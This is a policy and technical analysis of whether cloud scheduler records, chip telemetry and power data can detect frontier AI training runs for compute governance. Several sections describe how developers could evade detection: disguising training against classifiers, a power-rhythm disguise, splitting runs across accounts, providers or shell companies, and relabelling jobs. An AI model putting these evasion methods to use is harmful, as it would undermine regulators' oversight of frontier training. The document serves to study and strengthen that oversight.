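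According to Baker Botts, the 2024 proposal would have required providers to certify each year that they had a programme for identifying foreign customers, and made them responsible for their foreign resellers. Its reporting duty would have given providers a reason to keep evidence of training.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated helping to train certain models for companies based in listed countries as a "red flag", a warning sign that obliges a seller to make further inquiries. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to cover cloud services, which the earlier chip controls did not appear to do. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the bureau had not formally repealed it by mid-2026 but planned to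 do so by the end of September.

When the bureau dropped the rule, it also warned that cloud services used to train models for companies headquartered in China may need a licence. Kharon reports that the warning applies if the provider has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, based on public information or facts from the customer. Both that test and the chip count in the November 2026 rule depend mainly on who the customer is. Export law generally requires companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, but for a cloud provider those would normally be contracts and shipping papers, not lists of jobs.

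In the EU, a law separate from the AI Act requires operators to report the energy performance of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, roughly 50 eight-GPU nodes. Heim and colleagues note that these reports include power, data traffic and the total data stored and processed. The law covers far smaller sites than the US executive order would have, but the reports give only site-wide totals, not figures for each customer or job.

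## Other workloads that leave similar records

Most jobs on a GPU cluster are far too small to mistake for frontier training. The difficult cases are other workloads that need many accelerators at once: scientific simulations, benchmark tests, services that answer users' requests, reinforcement learning and large batches of experiments.

### A few large jobs use most of the GPU time

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analyses a Slurm cluster of 100 nodes with eight H100s each. From December 2024 to March 2025, a single Japanese project used the cluster to continue pretraining two existing language models of about 70 billion parameters each and to adapt them to medical work.

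| Job size | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| 2–4 nodes | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| 5–16 nodes | 10.3% | 22.1% |
| 17 nodes or more | 3.3% | 73.3% |

Most jobs run on a single node, but jobs of 17 nodes or more use almost three-quarters of the GPU-hours.

*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found an even sharper split in the Shanghai AI Laboratory's records from March to August 2023. On Kalos, a cluster of 2,416 A100s, pretraining made up 3.2% of about 20,000 GPU jobs but used 94.0% of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs, which test partly trained models, made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the time. On Seren, a Slurm cluster of similar size, pretraining made up 0.9% of the jobs and used 69.5% of the time. The median job on both clusters lasted two minutes.

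Filtering by size is therefore a good first step on a cluster built for language models. On Kalos it would leave a few hundred jobs, and pretraining would account for most of their GPU time. The filter works less well on clusters with more varied users. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) covers ten days on a university GPU cluster, when 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemistry and chemical engineering departments reserved 61% of the GPU time, and computer science reserved 5%. Some of the chemists may have been training models, but GPU use alone doesn't prove that a job is AI work.

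None of these clusters is large enough for a frontier training run, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a large cloud provider. A newer public dataset, *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026), contains Slurm records with eligible, start and end times from a French centre for nuclear and particle physics. Researchers could use such records to estimate how often a search would mistake ordinary scientific jobs for training runs, but not how often it would find a real one.

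### Week-long jobs and cancelled jobs

On SAKURAONE, 13.6% of jobs on 17 to 32 nodes ran for more than a week, which is consistent with the cluster's failure rate. Konishi and colleagues counted 21 faults in three months, or about 2.3 per 1,000 node-days, which matches the lower of the two Meta rates used earlier. At that rate, a 32-node job runs for an average of 13 days before a fault, so running for a week without interruption is normal for a medium-sized training job, though not for a frontier run that restarts on all its nodes after any fault.

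Cancelled jobs took up 73.5% of SAKURAONE's GPU time. Konishi and colleagues explain that engineers often can't predict how many training steps they will need, so they set a high maximum, watch the model's error fall, and stop the job when further training stops helping. Failed jobs made up 16.9% of all jobs but only 0.3% of the GPU time, so most must have failed soon after starting.

Similarly, in the Shanghai records, cancelled jobs made up about 7% of the total but used more than 60% of the GPU time, while failed jobs made up about 40% and used 10%. Large training jobs in both places thus often ended as CANCELLED, but that state does not mean the training succeeded. Shanghai's users also cancelled jobs to change settings after a sudden rise in error, or because a job had stalled without an error message. On SAKURAONE, people also cancelled jobs by hand because of some hardware faults.

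### Scientific simulation

A simulation of the atmosphere or a galaxy typically divides space among the nodes. Neighbouring regions exchange results at every time step, so all the nodes must start together, and one failure usually stops the whole job. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* points out that some simulations tolerate failures less well than AI training. A training program can sometimes discard one node's share of a batch and continue, but a fluid simulation that loses a region must return to a checkpoint.

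*Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (Frontiere, Emberson and colleagues, 2025) describes Frontier-E, a simulation of the universe with four trillion particles. It ran on 9,000 nodes of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for just over a week and wrote more than 90 petabytes of checkpoints. Each node has four GPUs, so the simulation used 36,000 GPUs and at least 6 million accelerator-hours, about as many hours as the Apertus team estimated for training its 70-billion-parameter model.

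Frontier-E's restarts would probably also have looked like those of a training run. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* estimates two failures per 100,000 node-hours on Frontier, or about 0.5 per 1,000 node-days. At that rate, a job on 9,000 nodes would fail every 5.6 hours on average, or about 30 times in a week. A training run on 2,048 nodes at Meta's lower rate fails every 5.1 hours, so attempts at the two jobs would last almost the same time.

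An upper limit on computation isn't enough to distinguish other workloads from large AI training runs either. Each of Frontier's GPUs can perform at most about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second, so 36,000 of them could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ in a week, close to the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But Frontier-E mostly used more precise, slower arithmetic, and its highest measured speed was 513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that speed, it would have performed only about 3 × 10²³ operations in a week.

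Few simulations are this large. The Frontier study used 331,640 multi-node jobs from 2024, some of which may have been AI work. It describes time limits of 12 or 24 hours as typical for supercomputers, and the average running time on Frontier was 46% of the average time requested. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 75,703 GPU jobs from March 2025 on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in California. Of these jobs, 85% used a single node, and multi-node jobs of most sizes lasted about two hours on average. No job ran for more than 48 hours, because the queue rules did not allow it.

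With limits like these, a long simulation has to run as a series of jobs, just as a long training run does. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) studied Summit, another Oak Ridge supercomputer, where 29 users accounted for more than 82% of the node-hours. Their work included more than 1,100 jobs of the same size, about 4,300 node-hours each. Joining jobs by user and size could easily make such a series look like one training run.

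Total time at full size distinguishes these workloads from training runs better than the length of any single job does. Frontier-E occupied 96% of its machine for a week, while a frontier training run needs thousands of accelerators for months. A public supercomputer is shared among many projects, so it could seldom give one project most of its nodes for that long. Its managers also approve projects in advance and know their purpose, which a cloud provider may not.

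GPU utilisation, where Slurm records it, might also help distinguish training runs from other workloads. On Perlmutter, the median job on 512 or more GPUs had a utilisation of about 20%, compared with 98.4% for SAKURAONE's jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. But a well-optimised simulation can keep its GPUs busy too. Frontier-E, for example, spent more than 90% of its solver time on GPUs.

### Benchmark runs

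Operators test new clusters with programs that use nearly every node. One such program is Linpack, which solves a huge system of equations and determines a machine's place in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. The SAKURAONE cluster ran it on 784 of its 800 GPUs for 389 seconds. In the scheduler's records, that run would be among the cluster's largest jobs by GPU count, but it used only about 85 accelerator-hours.

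Some benchmarks train language models. MLPerf, for example, measures how long a cluster takes to train a model to a set quality. On 768 GPUs, SAKURAONE took 42 minutes to complete the test based on pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. A test that fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model by training a small set of added parameters took 76 seconds. Someone who read the submission command for the GPT-3 test would correctly conclude that the job was pretraining, but it used about 540 accelerator-hours, compared with 21.2 million for the Llama 3 figures used earlier.

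Duration therefore separates benchmarks from frontier training almost perfectly, but a search that looked only at each customer's largest job would often return a benchmark. That benchmark can still be useful, because it shows how many accelerators the customer could use together. A full-size test may also come shortly before a real training run, or follow repairs in the middle of one.

### Inference services

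A large language model may need several nodes to answer requests. Many services also divide the work into two phases. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt at once. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. These phases suit different hardware, so an operator may run them on separate machines, which then have to exchange large amounts of data quickly.

*Taming the Chaos* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance manages such services on tens of thousands of GPUs, using a platform based on Kubernetes. ByteDance puts a service's prefill and decode machines in a "deployment group" and can require the whole group to be under the same network switch. Kubernetes supports similar arrangements through LeaderWorkerSet, an add-on for groups of pods that work together, and can also apply its all-or-nothing scheduling to these groups.

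The groups of nodes that serve a model are much smaller than a frontier training run, and they do not depend on one another. Suppose a service uses 2,000 nodes to run 500 copies of a model, each on four nodes. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 node-days, about 4.6 nodes would fail per day, as many as in a training run of the same size. But each failure would stop only one copy, or 0.2% of the service. An investigator who could see the groups would have strong evidence that the workload was not synchronous training.

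Demand for these services also rises and falls over the day, whereas a synchronous training run does not need to shrink every night. ByteDance adjusts the number of machines on a timetable or by how many tokens the decode machines produce each second. If answers become too slow, it can add 10% or 20% more capacity. Li and colleagues report that this system saves hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours a day. Even 200,000 would equal releasing about 8,300 GPUs around the clock, so changes of this size should be easy to see in allocation records.

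The daily cycle disappears if the customer keeps every copy running all the time, as they may be tempted to do when the machines are already paid for. It is also absent when a model generates text that nobody is waiting for, such as training data for another model. SAKURAONE's designers planned for up to 100 nodes, the entire cluster, to generate data at once. GPU utilisation doesn't distinguish these workloads from training, because decode machines can report high utilisation even when they have little work.

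Inference jobs can be hard to identify in Slurm records. *OmniPilot* (2026) reports that only 903 of 500,000 jobs in one Slurm database looked like uses of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not read users' job scripts, so they may have missed many more. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) divided jobs on an academic cluster into serving, batch inference and training by searching their metadata for keywords, which works only if users choose descriptive names.

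### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each step combines training with text generation like that of an inference service.

Generation often takes most of the time. Gholipour et al. (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 steps for a 32-billion-parameter model. Generation took 49% of the time with ordinary answers and 58% when they lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning. *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70% for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs. In that test, GPUs that finished their answers early sat idle until the longest answer was done.

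The scheduler records none of this if a single job covers both activities, because the job holds the same nodes whether they are generating, training or waiting. When every update has to wait for all the answers, one failed machine can stop the whole job, as in pretraining.

The records look different if engineers generate answers on separate machines. These machines can work independently, so losing one reduces the supply of answers but doesn't necessarily stop the training. Engineers could also add or remove them during the run. The scheduler might then record a training job of constant size alongside a pool of machines that grows and shrinks. A company that trained one model while serving another would leave the same pattern.

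Published examples of reinforcement learning runs are small. *RL in the Wild* (2025) studied runs on clusters of 128 and 16 GPUs. In *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers with a 96-GPU cluster stopped each run after 20 or 40 hours, depending on model size. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 763 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning run behind the released model, compared with about 25,100 for the main phase of continued pretraining. Those figures leave out tests, retries and discarded runs, so the developers' total use was higher.

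A company could run the same process on thousands of accelerators for weeks, and size and duration would then no longer distinguish it from pretraining. An estimate of its computation would probably be too high if it relied on the earlier assumption that a pretraining run reaches a fifth to a third of its accelerators' peak. Li and colleagues describe decoding as limited by memory speed, not arithmetic, so a job that spends most of its time generating text would reach a smaller share of that peak.

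### Large batches of small experiments

Users of shared clusters often submit thousands of jobs. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) found an average of about 11,000 jobs per user on Eagle, an American supercomputer, in a little over four years. On Japan's Fugaku, the average was about 7,000. A customer's total can therefore reach millions of accelerator-hours even if none of their jobs is large.

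At the Shanghai laboratory, developers tested each new version of a model on about 60 sets of questions and usually submitted the tests together. Most of these jobs used fewer than four GPUs. The laboratory reserved most of its machines for pretraining jobs, which were much larger. The test jobs had low priority and waited longer in the queue than the pretraining jobs did, so a long wait on a cluster run this way is a sign of a small job.

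Job size is enough to distinguish ordinary experiments from frontier training, but not from a run that a customer has split into many jobs. End times can also help, because independent experiments usually finish at different times and a crash in one leaves the rest running. If 16 jobs form one synchronous run, a crash in one will stop or stall the other 15.

End times can mislead about whether jobs belong to the same run. Separate experiments with a fixed time limit, such as the 40-hour reinforcement learning runs, end together if they start together. With Meta's replica method, one part of a single run can fail while the rest continues.

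*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) uses records of 500 jobs that trained models with 7 billion to 100 billion parameters on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. All 500 used the same code, so similar submission commands would be weak evidence that two jobs belonged to the same run.

Small jobs can also help identify a large one. If a batch of 60 short GPU jobs appears each time a long job saves a checkpoint, the long job is more likely to be training a language model than simulating the climate. But scientists also analyse their results in batches, and a developer may test its checkpoints on another cluster.

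### Comparing the records

Table entries marked M are based on published measurements or descriptions of real systems, and those marked R are inferred from how the work runs. The pretraining row assumes that the whole job restarts after a failure.

| Workload | Size | Duration | Simultaneous start | Restarts | Usual end state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pretraining | 16,384 GPUs for Llama 3 (M) | Weeks or months, over many jobs (M) | All nodes (R) | Almost nine interruptions a day for Llama 3 (M) | Often cancelled on smaller clusters (M) |
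| Scientific simulation | Up to 36,000 GPUs, but usually one node on Perlmutter (M) | Hours per job, just over a week for Frontier-E (M) | All nodes (R) | About four a day for Frontier-E (R) | Completed or out of time (R) |
| Benchmark | 784 GPUs on SAKURAONE (M) | 1 to 42 minutes on 768 or more GPUs (M) | All nodes (R) | Rare (R) | Completed (R) |
| Inference service | Tens of thousands of GPUs at ByteDance (M), in small groups (R) | Indefinite (R) | Each group separately (R) | One group at a time (R) | Deleted when demand falls (R) |
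| Reinforcement learning | 32 GPUs in one study (M), possibly thousands (R) | 20 or 40 hours in one study (M), possibly weeks (R) | All nodes, if generation and training share a job (R) | Like pretraining, if they share a job (R) | Completed, cancelled or out of time (R) |
| Small experiments | Mostly under four GPUs for Shanghai's evaluation jobs (M) | Usually minutes (M) | Each job separately (R) | Each job separately (R) | Completed or failed (R) |

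Duration at a large, steady size is the most useful feature for identifying training runs. It rules out benchmarks and nearly all simulations, including Frontier-E, but not an inference service that always runs at full capacity or a customer who fills the same nodes with one experiment after another.

The number of nodes that have to start and stop together is a better test for distinguishing a training run from serving users or running separate experiments. Thousands of nodes that stop at the same moment several times a day are unlikely to be doing either of those. The test fails if the training system restarts without the scheduler recording it, or if the customer splits the run into parts that can fail separately. It also doesn't distinguish training from simulations, which depend on all their nodes in the same way.

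End states are the weakest feature, because they often don't show why a job stopped.

None of these features distinguishes frontier pretraining from large-scale reinforcement learning in a single job. They also don't distinguish it from continued pretraining of an existing model, because a scheduler doesn't record whether a job started with random parameters or with someone else's finished model.

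## How far the records can identify a frontier training run

Relying on scheduler records to find frontier training runs makes sense only if four claims are true:

1. Frontier training runs leave a characteristic pattern in the records.
2. Few other workloads leave the same pattern.
3. Someone with a duty to report such runs can see the records.
4. Hiding a run costs a developer more than it gains.

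Researchers can test the claims about patterns with data from clusters. The claims about duties and costs depend more on law, contracts and money.

### The pattern that remains

A training run this large needs thousands of GPUs, whatever its job name, time limit or recovery software. A developer would need about 16,000 H100s to perform 5 × 10²⁵ operations in three months at the speed Meta reported. Over a year, it would need about 4,000, which is still far more than almost any other job uses.

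Heim and colleagues expected frontier-scale training in 2024 to be distinguishable by its tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant rate of computation, communication patterns that follow how engineers split the model, and low traffic to outside networks during the run. Of these features, scheduler records contain only the number of accelerators. They also contain the run's duration and often show simultaneous starts and stops. The other three features come from chip and network measurements.

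A job's duration gives some indication of the kind of work it does. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* reports that pretraining and fine-tuning jobs differ in their distributions of durations, both in the Shanghai laboratory's records and on another cluster. But it also describes schedulers as "largely blind" to what jobs mean, and says that predictions of a job's duration from its name and user are typically poor. It proposes having a language model read each job's source code and logs, but a cloud provider normally can't do this with a customer's jobs.

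The published evidence for a pattern is also narrow, because much of it comes from Meta and few other frontier developers have described their runs in as much detail. Restarts appear less often in the records as recovery systems improve. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says that newer training algorithms could let developers use scattered hardware instead of one large data centre.

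These changes affect restarts and location more than the total hardware used, although no single scheduler records that total for a run spread over several sites. The claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that a frontier run appears as thousands of accelerators controlled by one customer for weeks or months. This pattern is less distinctive than the combination of gang scheduling, duration, restarts and resizing would be, and other large workloads can share it.

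### Where the 95% figure comes from

A 95% accuracy figure recurs in discussions of whether providers could recognise training. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached this accuracy at "distinguishing AI workloads across ten different model architectures". Ansari restates the figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, which is not what the experiment tested.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released the data in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. They ran 3,430 training jobs, which they labelled by hand, on a cluster with 224 GPU nodes, each with two Nvidia V100s. The jobs covered ten families of neural network, but about 86% trained image models. Only 361 trained language models, all versions of BERT, which is small by current standards.

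The data included seven readings for each GPU: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use and how much was free, two temperatures, and the power draw. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) identified the network correctly 93% of the time using one minute of readings from the middle of each job, and 83% of the time using the first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that different jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

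Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings from each entire job instead of from one minute of it. They divided the readings into equal windows and calculated the mean or the variation within each, which raised accuracy above 95%.

These classifiers distinguished one type of neural network from another. Every job in the data was AI training, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often a classifier would mistake a simulation or an inference service for training.

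The result also could not carry over to scheduler records, because it depended on sensor readings that an ordinary job record lacks. No job in the study could have used more than 448 GPUs. The classifiers may also have looked more accurate than they were, because Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 series of GPU readings into training and test sets, apparently without keeping the series from each job together. Two GPUs in the same job produce similar readings, so the test set could contain near-copies of series that the classifier had already seen.

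Heim and colleagues give further reasons for caution. The researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software than real customers use. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, also judge that the available datasets do not represent frontier training.

### A test with disguised training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether they could tell that a GPU was training a model, which is closer to the question a regulator would ask. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. They tried to disguise 421 of the training runs as other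 work.

Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia's standard software can take once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They improved it over five rounds, each time inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings | 98.2% |
| Training correctly detected | 98.9% |
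| Other work wrongly flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Accuracy on a GPU model missing from the classifier's training data | Over 99% |
| Average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises, designed without access to the classifier | 95.2% |
| Detection of unfamiliar disguises, designed with access to an earlier classifier | 43–87% |

Rahman and Tajdari never split one run's readings between the training and test data, so their figures are more trustworthy than the 95% from MIT. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion, and Rahman and Tajdari supply evidence that was missing then.

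A job's summary alone may not be enough to identify training. In one of their side experiments, 101 of 286 non-training configurations on one GPU model had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. The classifier needed data on how the readings changed over time, but a scheduler normally records when a job started and ended, not how its activity varied in between.

The study's runs were much smaller than frontier training runs. Each used at most eight GPUs in a single node, while Llama 3's training used up to 2,048 nodes. The classifier also needs accurate readings, and a company that controls its own machines could falsify them unless the hardware prevented it.

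Even a classifier that always detected training correctly could not identify a frontier run by itself, because it would also flag someone fine-tuning a small model for ten minutes. On a cluster that a customer uses mainly to develop models, it would flag much of the work. Chip readings are good evidence of the kind of work, but someone would still need the scheduler's records, or an equivalent, to judge its size from which GPUs were working together and for how long.

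### Classifiers that use scheduler fields alone

Researchers have trained classifiers on scheduler records to predict a job's outcome, not to identify what it computes. *Machine Learning for Predictive Analytics of Compute Cluster Jobs* (2018) used past logs and information available at submission, including the user's history, to predict which jobs would fail because they had requested too few resources. *Feature Selection for Learning to Predict Outcomes of Compute Cluster Jobs* (2020) describes a model trained on Slurm records from Kansas State University, and notes that the number of processor cores and the memory that users request are not enough to predict how a job will turn out.

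No classifier that uses only scheduler fields appears to have been tested on frontier training runs. The classifiers that use chip readings haven't been tested on them either. Reuel and colleagues list workload classification as an open problem, and it is still unsolved for scheduler records.

There are few frontier runs, so it is hard to test convincingly whether a classifier can recognise them. If researchers obtained the records of 20 runs and a classifier recognised all of them, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, because a classifier that misses 14% of runs has about a 5% chance of recognising all 20. That calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If they came from three companies, each with its own software and habits, the result would be weaker evidence that the classifier could recognise a fourth company's runs.

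### Twenty runs among a million jobs

A classifier with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alarms when the jobs it is meant to detect are rare. In an invented example, a provider has records of a million jobs, 20 of which are frontier training runs (for simplicity, each run is a single job). The classifier detects 95% of the frontier runs and wrongly flags 5% of the other jobs.

| Jobs examined | Frontier runs among them | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
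|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 20 | 19 | About 50,000 | 0.04% |
| The 200 largest | 20 | 19 | 9 | 68% |

The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = *d* × *b* ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and *b* is the share of frontier runs among the jobs examined. In both rows of the table, a flag multiplies the odds that a job is a frontier run by 19 (95% divided by 5%). Among all jobs, the odds start at about 1 to 50,000, so a flagged job is still very unlikely to be a frontier run. Among the 200 largest jobs, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 19 to 9.

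Identifying a frontier training run therefore depends mostly on sorting jobs by size. Without that step, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002% for half of the flags to be correct. Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06% would produce about 30,600 false flags among a million jobs. About 97% of the flags in their own tests were correct, partly because training made up 62% of the runs they collected.

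The 68% is probably too high, because the example assumes the false-alarm rate is the same for large jobs as for small ones. The 180 other large jobs would include inference services, reinforcement learning and simulations, which look more like frontier training than a typical small job does. If the classifier wrongly flagged half of the 180, it would produce 90 false flags, and only 17% of all flags would be correct.

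The example also assumes that every frontier run is among the 200 largest jobs. If developers had split five of the 20 runs into smaller jobs, the size filter would discard those five, and no later check would recover them. Joining related jobs before sorting by size reduces this problem and also prevents one run with 280 attempts from producing 280 flags.

When checks are repeated, a false-alarm rate that is low per check can also be high per workload. Suppose the provider checks each of the 180 other workloads once a day for 60 days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors were independent, about 95% of the workloads would be flagged at least once. In practice the share would be lower, because the same workload would tend to produce the same answer each day.

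How much nine false flags matter depends on what the provider does after flagging. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if flags are reported to a regulator. Seferis and Fist would rather flag too much than too little, because they think few companies can afford frontier training and a few unnecessary inspections are tolerable. With 28 flags, a provider could follow both pieces of advice by questioning all 28 customers and reporting only those whose answers are not credible.

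#### Why the size filter has to move

Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. To keep finding models of the same capability, a provider would have to steadily lower the minimum job size in its filter, which would let in a larger number of ordinary jobs.

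A run's size can also be a poor guide to what it achieves. In an example from Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, OpenAI improved a model's results on science and mathematics tests in 2024 by training it to reason. Epoch AI estimates that this training probably took less than 10% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4o, yet using the same amount for more pretraining would have brought almost no improvement. A filter designed to catch pretraining runs could miss such a run.

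### Who has a duty to look

Cloud providers are the natural candidates to report frontier runs because they know what hardware each customer has and increasingly host the scheduler. But customers often control the job history, and the main US and EU measures do not require providers to keep it.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how chip use can go unnoticed when no one is required to check the records. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through AWS. This became public only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents, although AWS presumably had billing records for the chips all along.

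In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described access to American cloud services as still unregulated. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill it discussed, would extend export controls to computing power used remotely. If the bill passed and the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules under it, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were unrestricted or licensed. The bureau's November 2026 rule addresses part of the same problem by requiring a licence to export advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a large data centre serving companies based in China or certain other countries. A requirement to check who a customer is does not oblige a provider to find out what the customer is training.

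A government could instead require customers who rent more than a certain number of accelerators to keep job records and show them on request. The provider would confirm that the total accelerator-hours matched its invoices. This would not catch a customer who relabelled jobs without changing the total, and it would work less well for developers with their own data centres, because no separate company invoices them. Current law mostly places no duty to report on anyone who can see the records, but legislation could change that without any new technology.

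### What hiding a run costs

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which concerns secret data centres under a possible treaty, states a simple condition for deterrence. A rational developer hides a run only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the chance of escaping, multiplied by the gain. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain, the developer is deterred when:

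*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *F*)

If the penalty equals the gain, detection has to succeed more than half the time. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough, but if it is only a tenth of the gain, the chance has to exceed 91%. A company that expects a new model to earn billions may regard an ordinary fine as a business expense. Deterring it would require very reliable detection or a more serious penalty, such as losing access to accelerators.

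The formula leaves out the overhead of the disguise itself, which can be large if the inspector measures physical activity. Rahman and Tajdari point out that training requires about three times as much computation per token as inference, because the program has to calculate how to change the parameters as well as produce an output. A developer can spread out or reduce this extra computation, but can't train the model without it.

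Synchronous training makes a data centre's power use rise and fall once per step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates this rhythm and presents a detector that follows it as it speeds up or slows down. Using five minutes of data, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged inference as training 1% of the time.

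They then tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one defeated the detector. In its strongest form, this disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, the disguise raised the computation needed for the same result by 93–267%. With the same increase, a run that would otherwise take 67 days on 16,384 H100s would take between 129 and 246 days. A developer who hid the run from a power meter this way would make it much larger in the billing and scheduler records.

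All the power data came from simulations, and other loads with a similar rhythm can trigger the detector. The simulated training steps lasted about 0.7 to two seconds. Llama 3's steps took about six seconds, and steps in Meta's test with about 98,000 GPUs took about 20 seconds. The detector may therefore need changes before it works on the largest runs.

Scheduler records are much easier to falsify than power meter readings. Renaming a job takes no effort, and splitting a run among several jobs may take little. The claim that hiding a run takes more effort than it is worth is therefore weakest for scheduler records, unless an inspector can check them against another source.

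### Dividing a run among accounts or providers

Compute structuring means dividing or changing a workload to avoid a rule that depends on its size or type. The name comes from banking, where criminals split a large deposit into smaller ones to stay below a reporting threshold. A developer might spread a run across several accounts or cloud providers so that no part of it reaches a legal limit.

Seferis and Fist argue that regulators could probably detect this, given five assumptions.

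| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training | Plausible while frontier runs need very large clusters, but weaker if developers can spread training over many sites |
| Providers can record hardware, time, network traffic and similar data for each workload | Mostly true for hardware and time, less certain for individual jobs |
| Providers know who their customers are | Uncertain, because customers can falsify much of this information |
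| Providers share reports on large workloads with one another or with a central body | Not yet the case, and likely to need new laws or a voluntary agreement |
| Developers want to finish a run within about 18 months | Likely, because a slower model would be out of date |

If all five hold, most of the problem can be solved by adding up a customer's large workloads, provided one body can see them all, because dividing a run doesn't reduce its total computation. Parts that run at the same time also have to exchange large amounts of data, and that traffic would stand out because a normal frontier run sends little outside its own cluster. Adding activity to disguise a workload doesn't remove the computation that training needs.

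Seferis and Fist say their approach fails in one case, when the parts of a training run work almost independently and exchange almost no data. They consider such training unproven for frontier models and recommend that governments watch for progress in it.

The argument has not been tested on providers' data. Its main weakness is that a developer could hide its identity by renting through shell companies. The screening rule could also mislabel other workloads as training, because it checks only whether total computation, speed and network bandwidth all exceed set limits. A large inference service could exceed all three, and Frontier-E, the simulation of the universe on 36,000 GPUs, probably could too. The rule is therefore better suited to choosing whom to inspect than to deciding who has trained a model.

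Scheduler records could supply the number of accelerators and the hours for this calculation, but not the amount of data that jobs exchanged. They would be more useful for parts that run one after another than for parts that run side by side.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) considers a different kind of inspection, in which chips regularly save evidence of what they have computed and an inspector examines a random sample of the chips. It proves that spreading a run over more chips, each for less time, can't reduce the chance of detection. Suppose an inspector samples 50 chips out of 100,000. If a run used 1,000 of the chips, the sample would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used 2,000 chips for half as long, the chance would be about 64%. By contrast, dividing a run into more jobs makes it harder to find by searching scheduler records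 for large jobs, because each job looks smaller.

### From a size filter to a follow-up

Heim and colleagues propose a process that uses more than one test. To prepare, a provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. It runs or simulates known workloads on each, then uses the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.

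Once the system is in use, the provider checks the identity of every customer who has or wants one of these configurations. The customer declares what the hardware is for. The provider tests the declaration automatically and investigates unclear cases.

| Step | What the provider does | What scheduler records can add |
|---|---|---|
| Size filter | Selects customers with enough hardware for frontier training | The number of accelerators that worked together, and for how long |
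| Declaration | Asks the customer what the hardware or a large workload is for | Evidence that may contradict the answer |
| Automated check | Runs a classifier on data from the cluster and its nodes | Job sizes and times, but no tested way to recognise training |
| Follow-up | Investigates when the classifier's answer is uncertain | Job names, commands and links between jobs, if the customer allows access |

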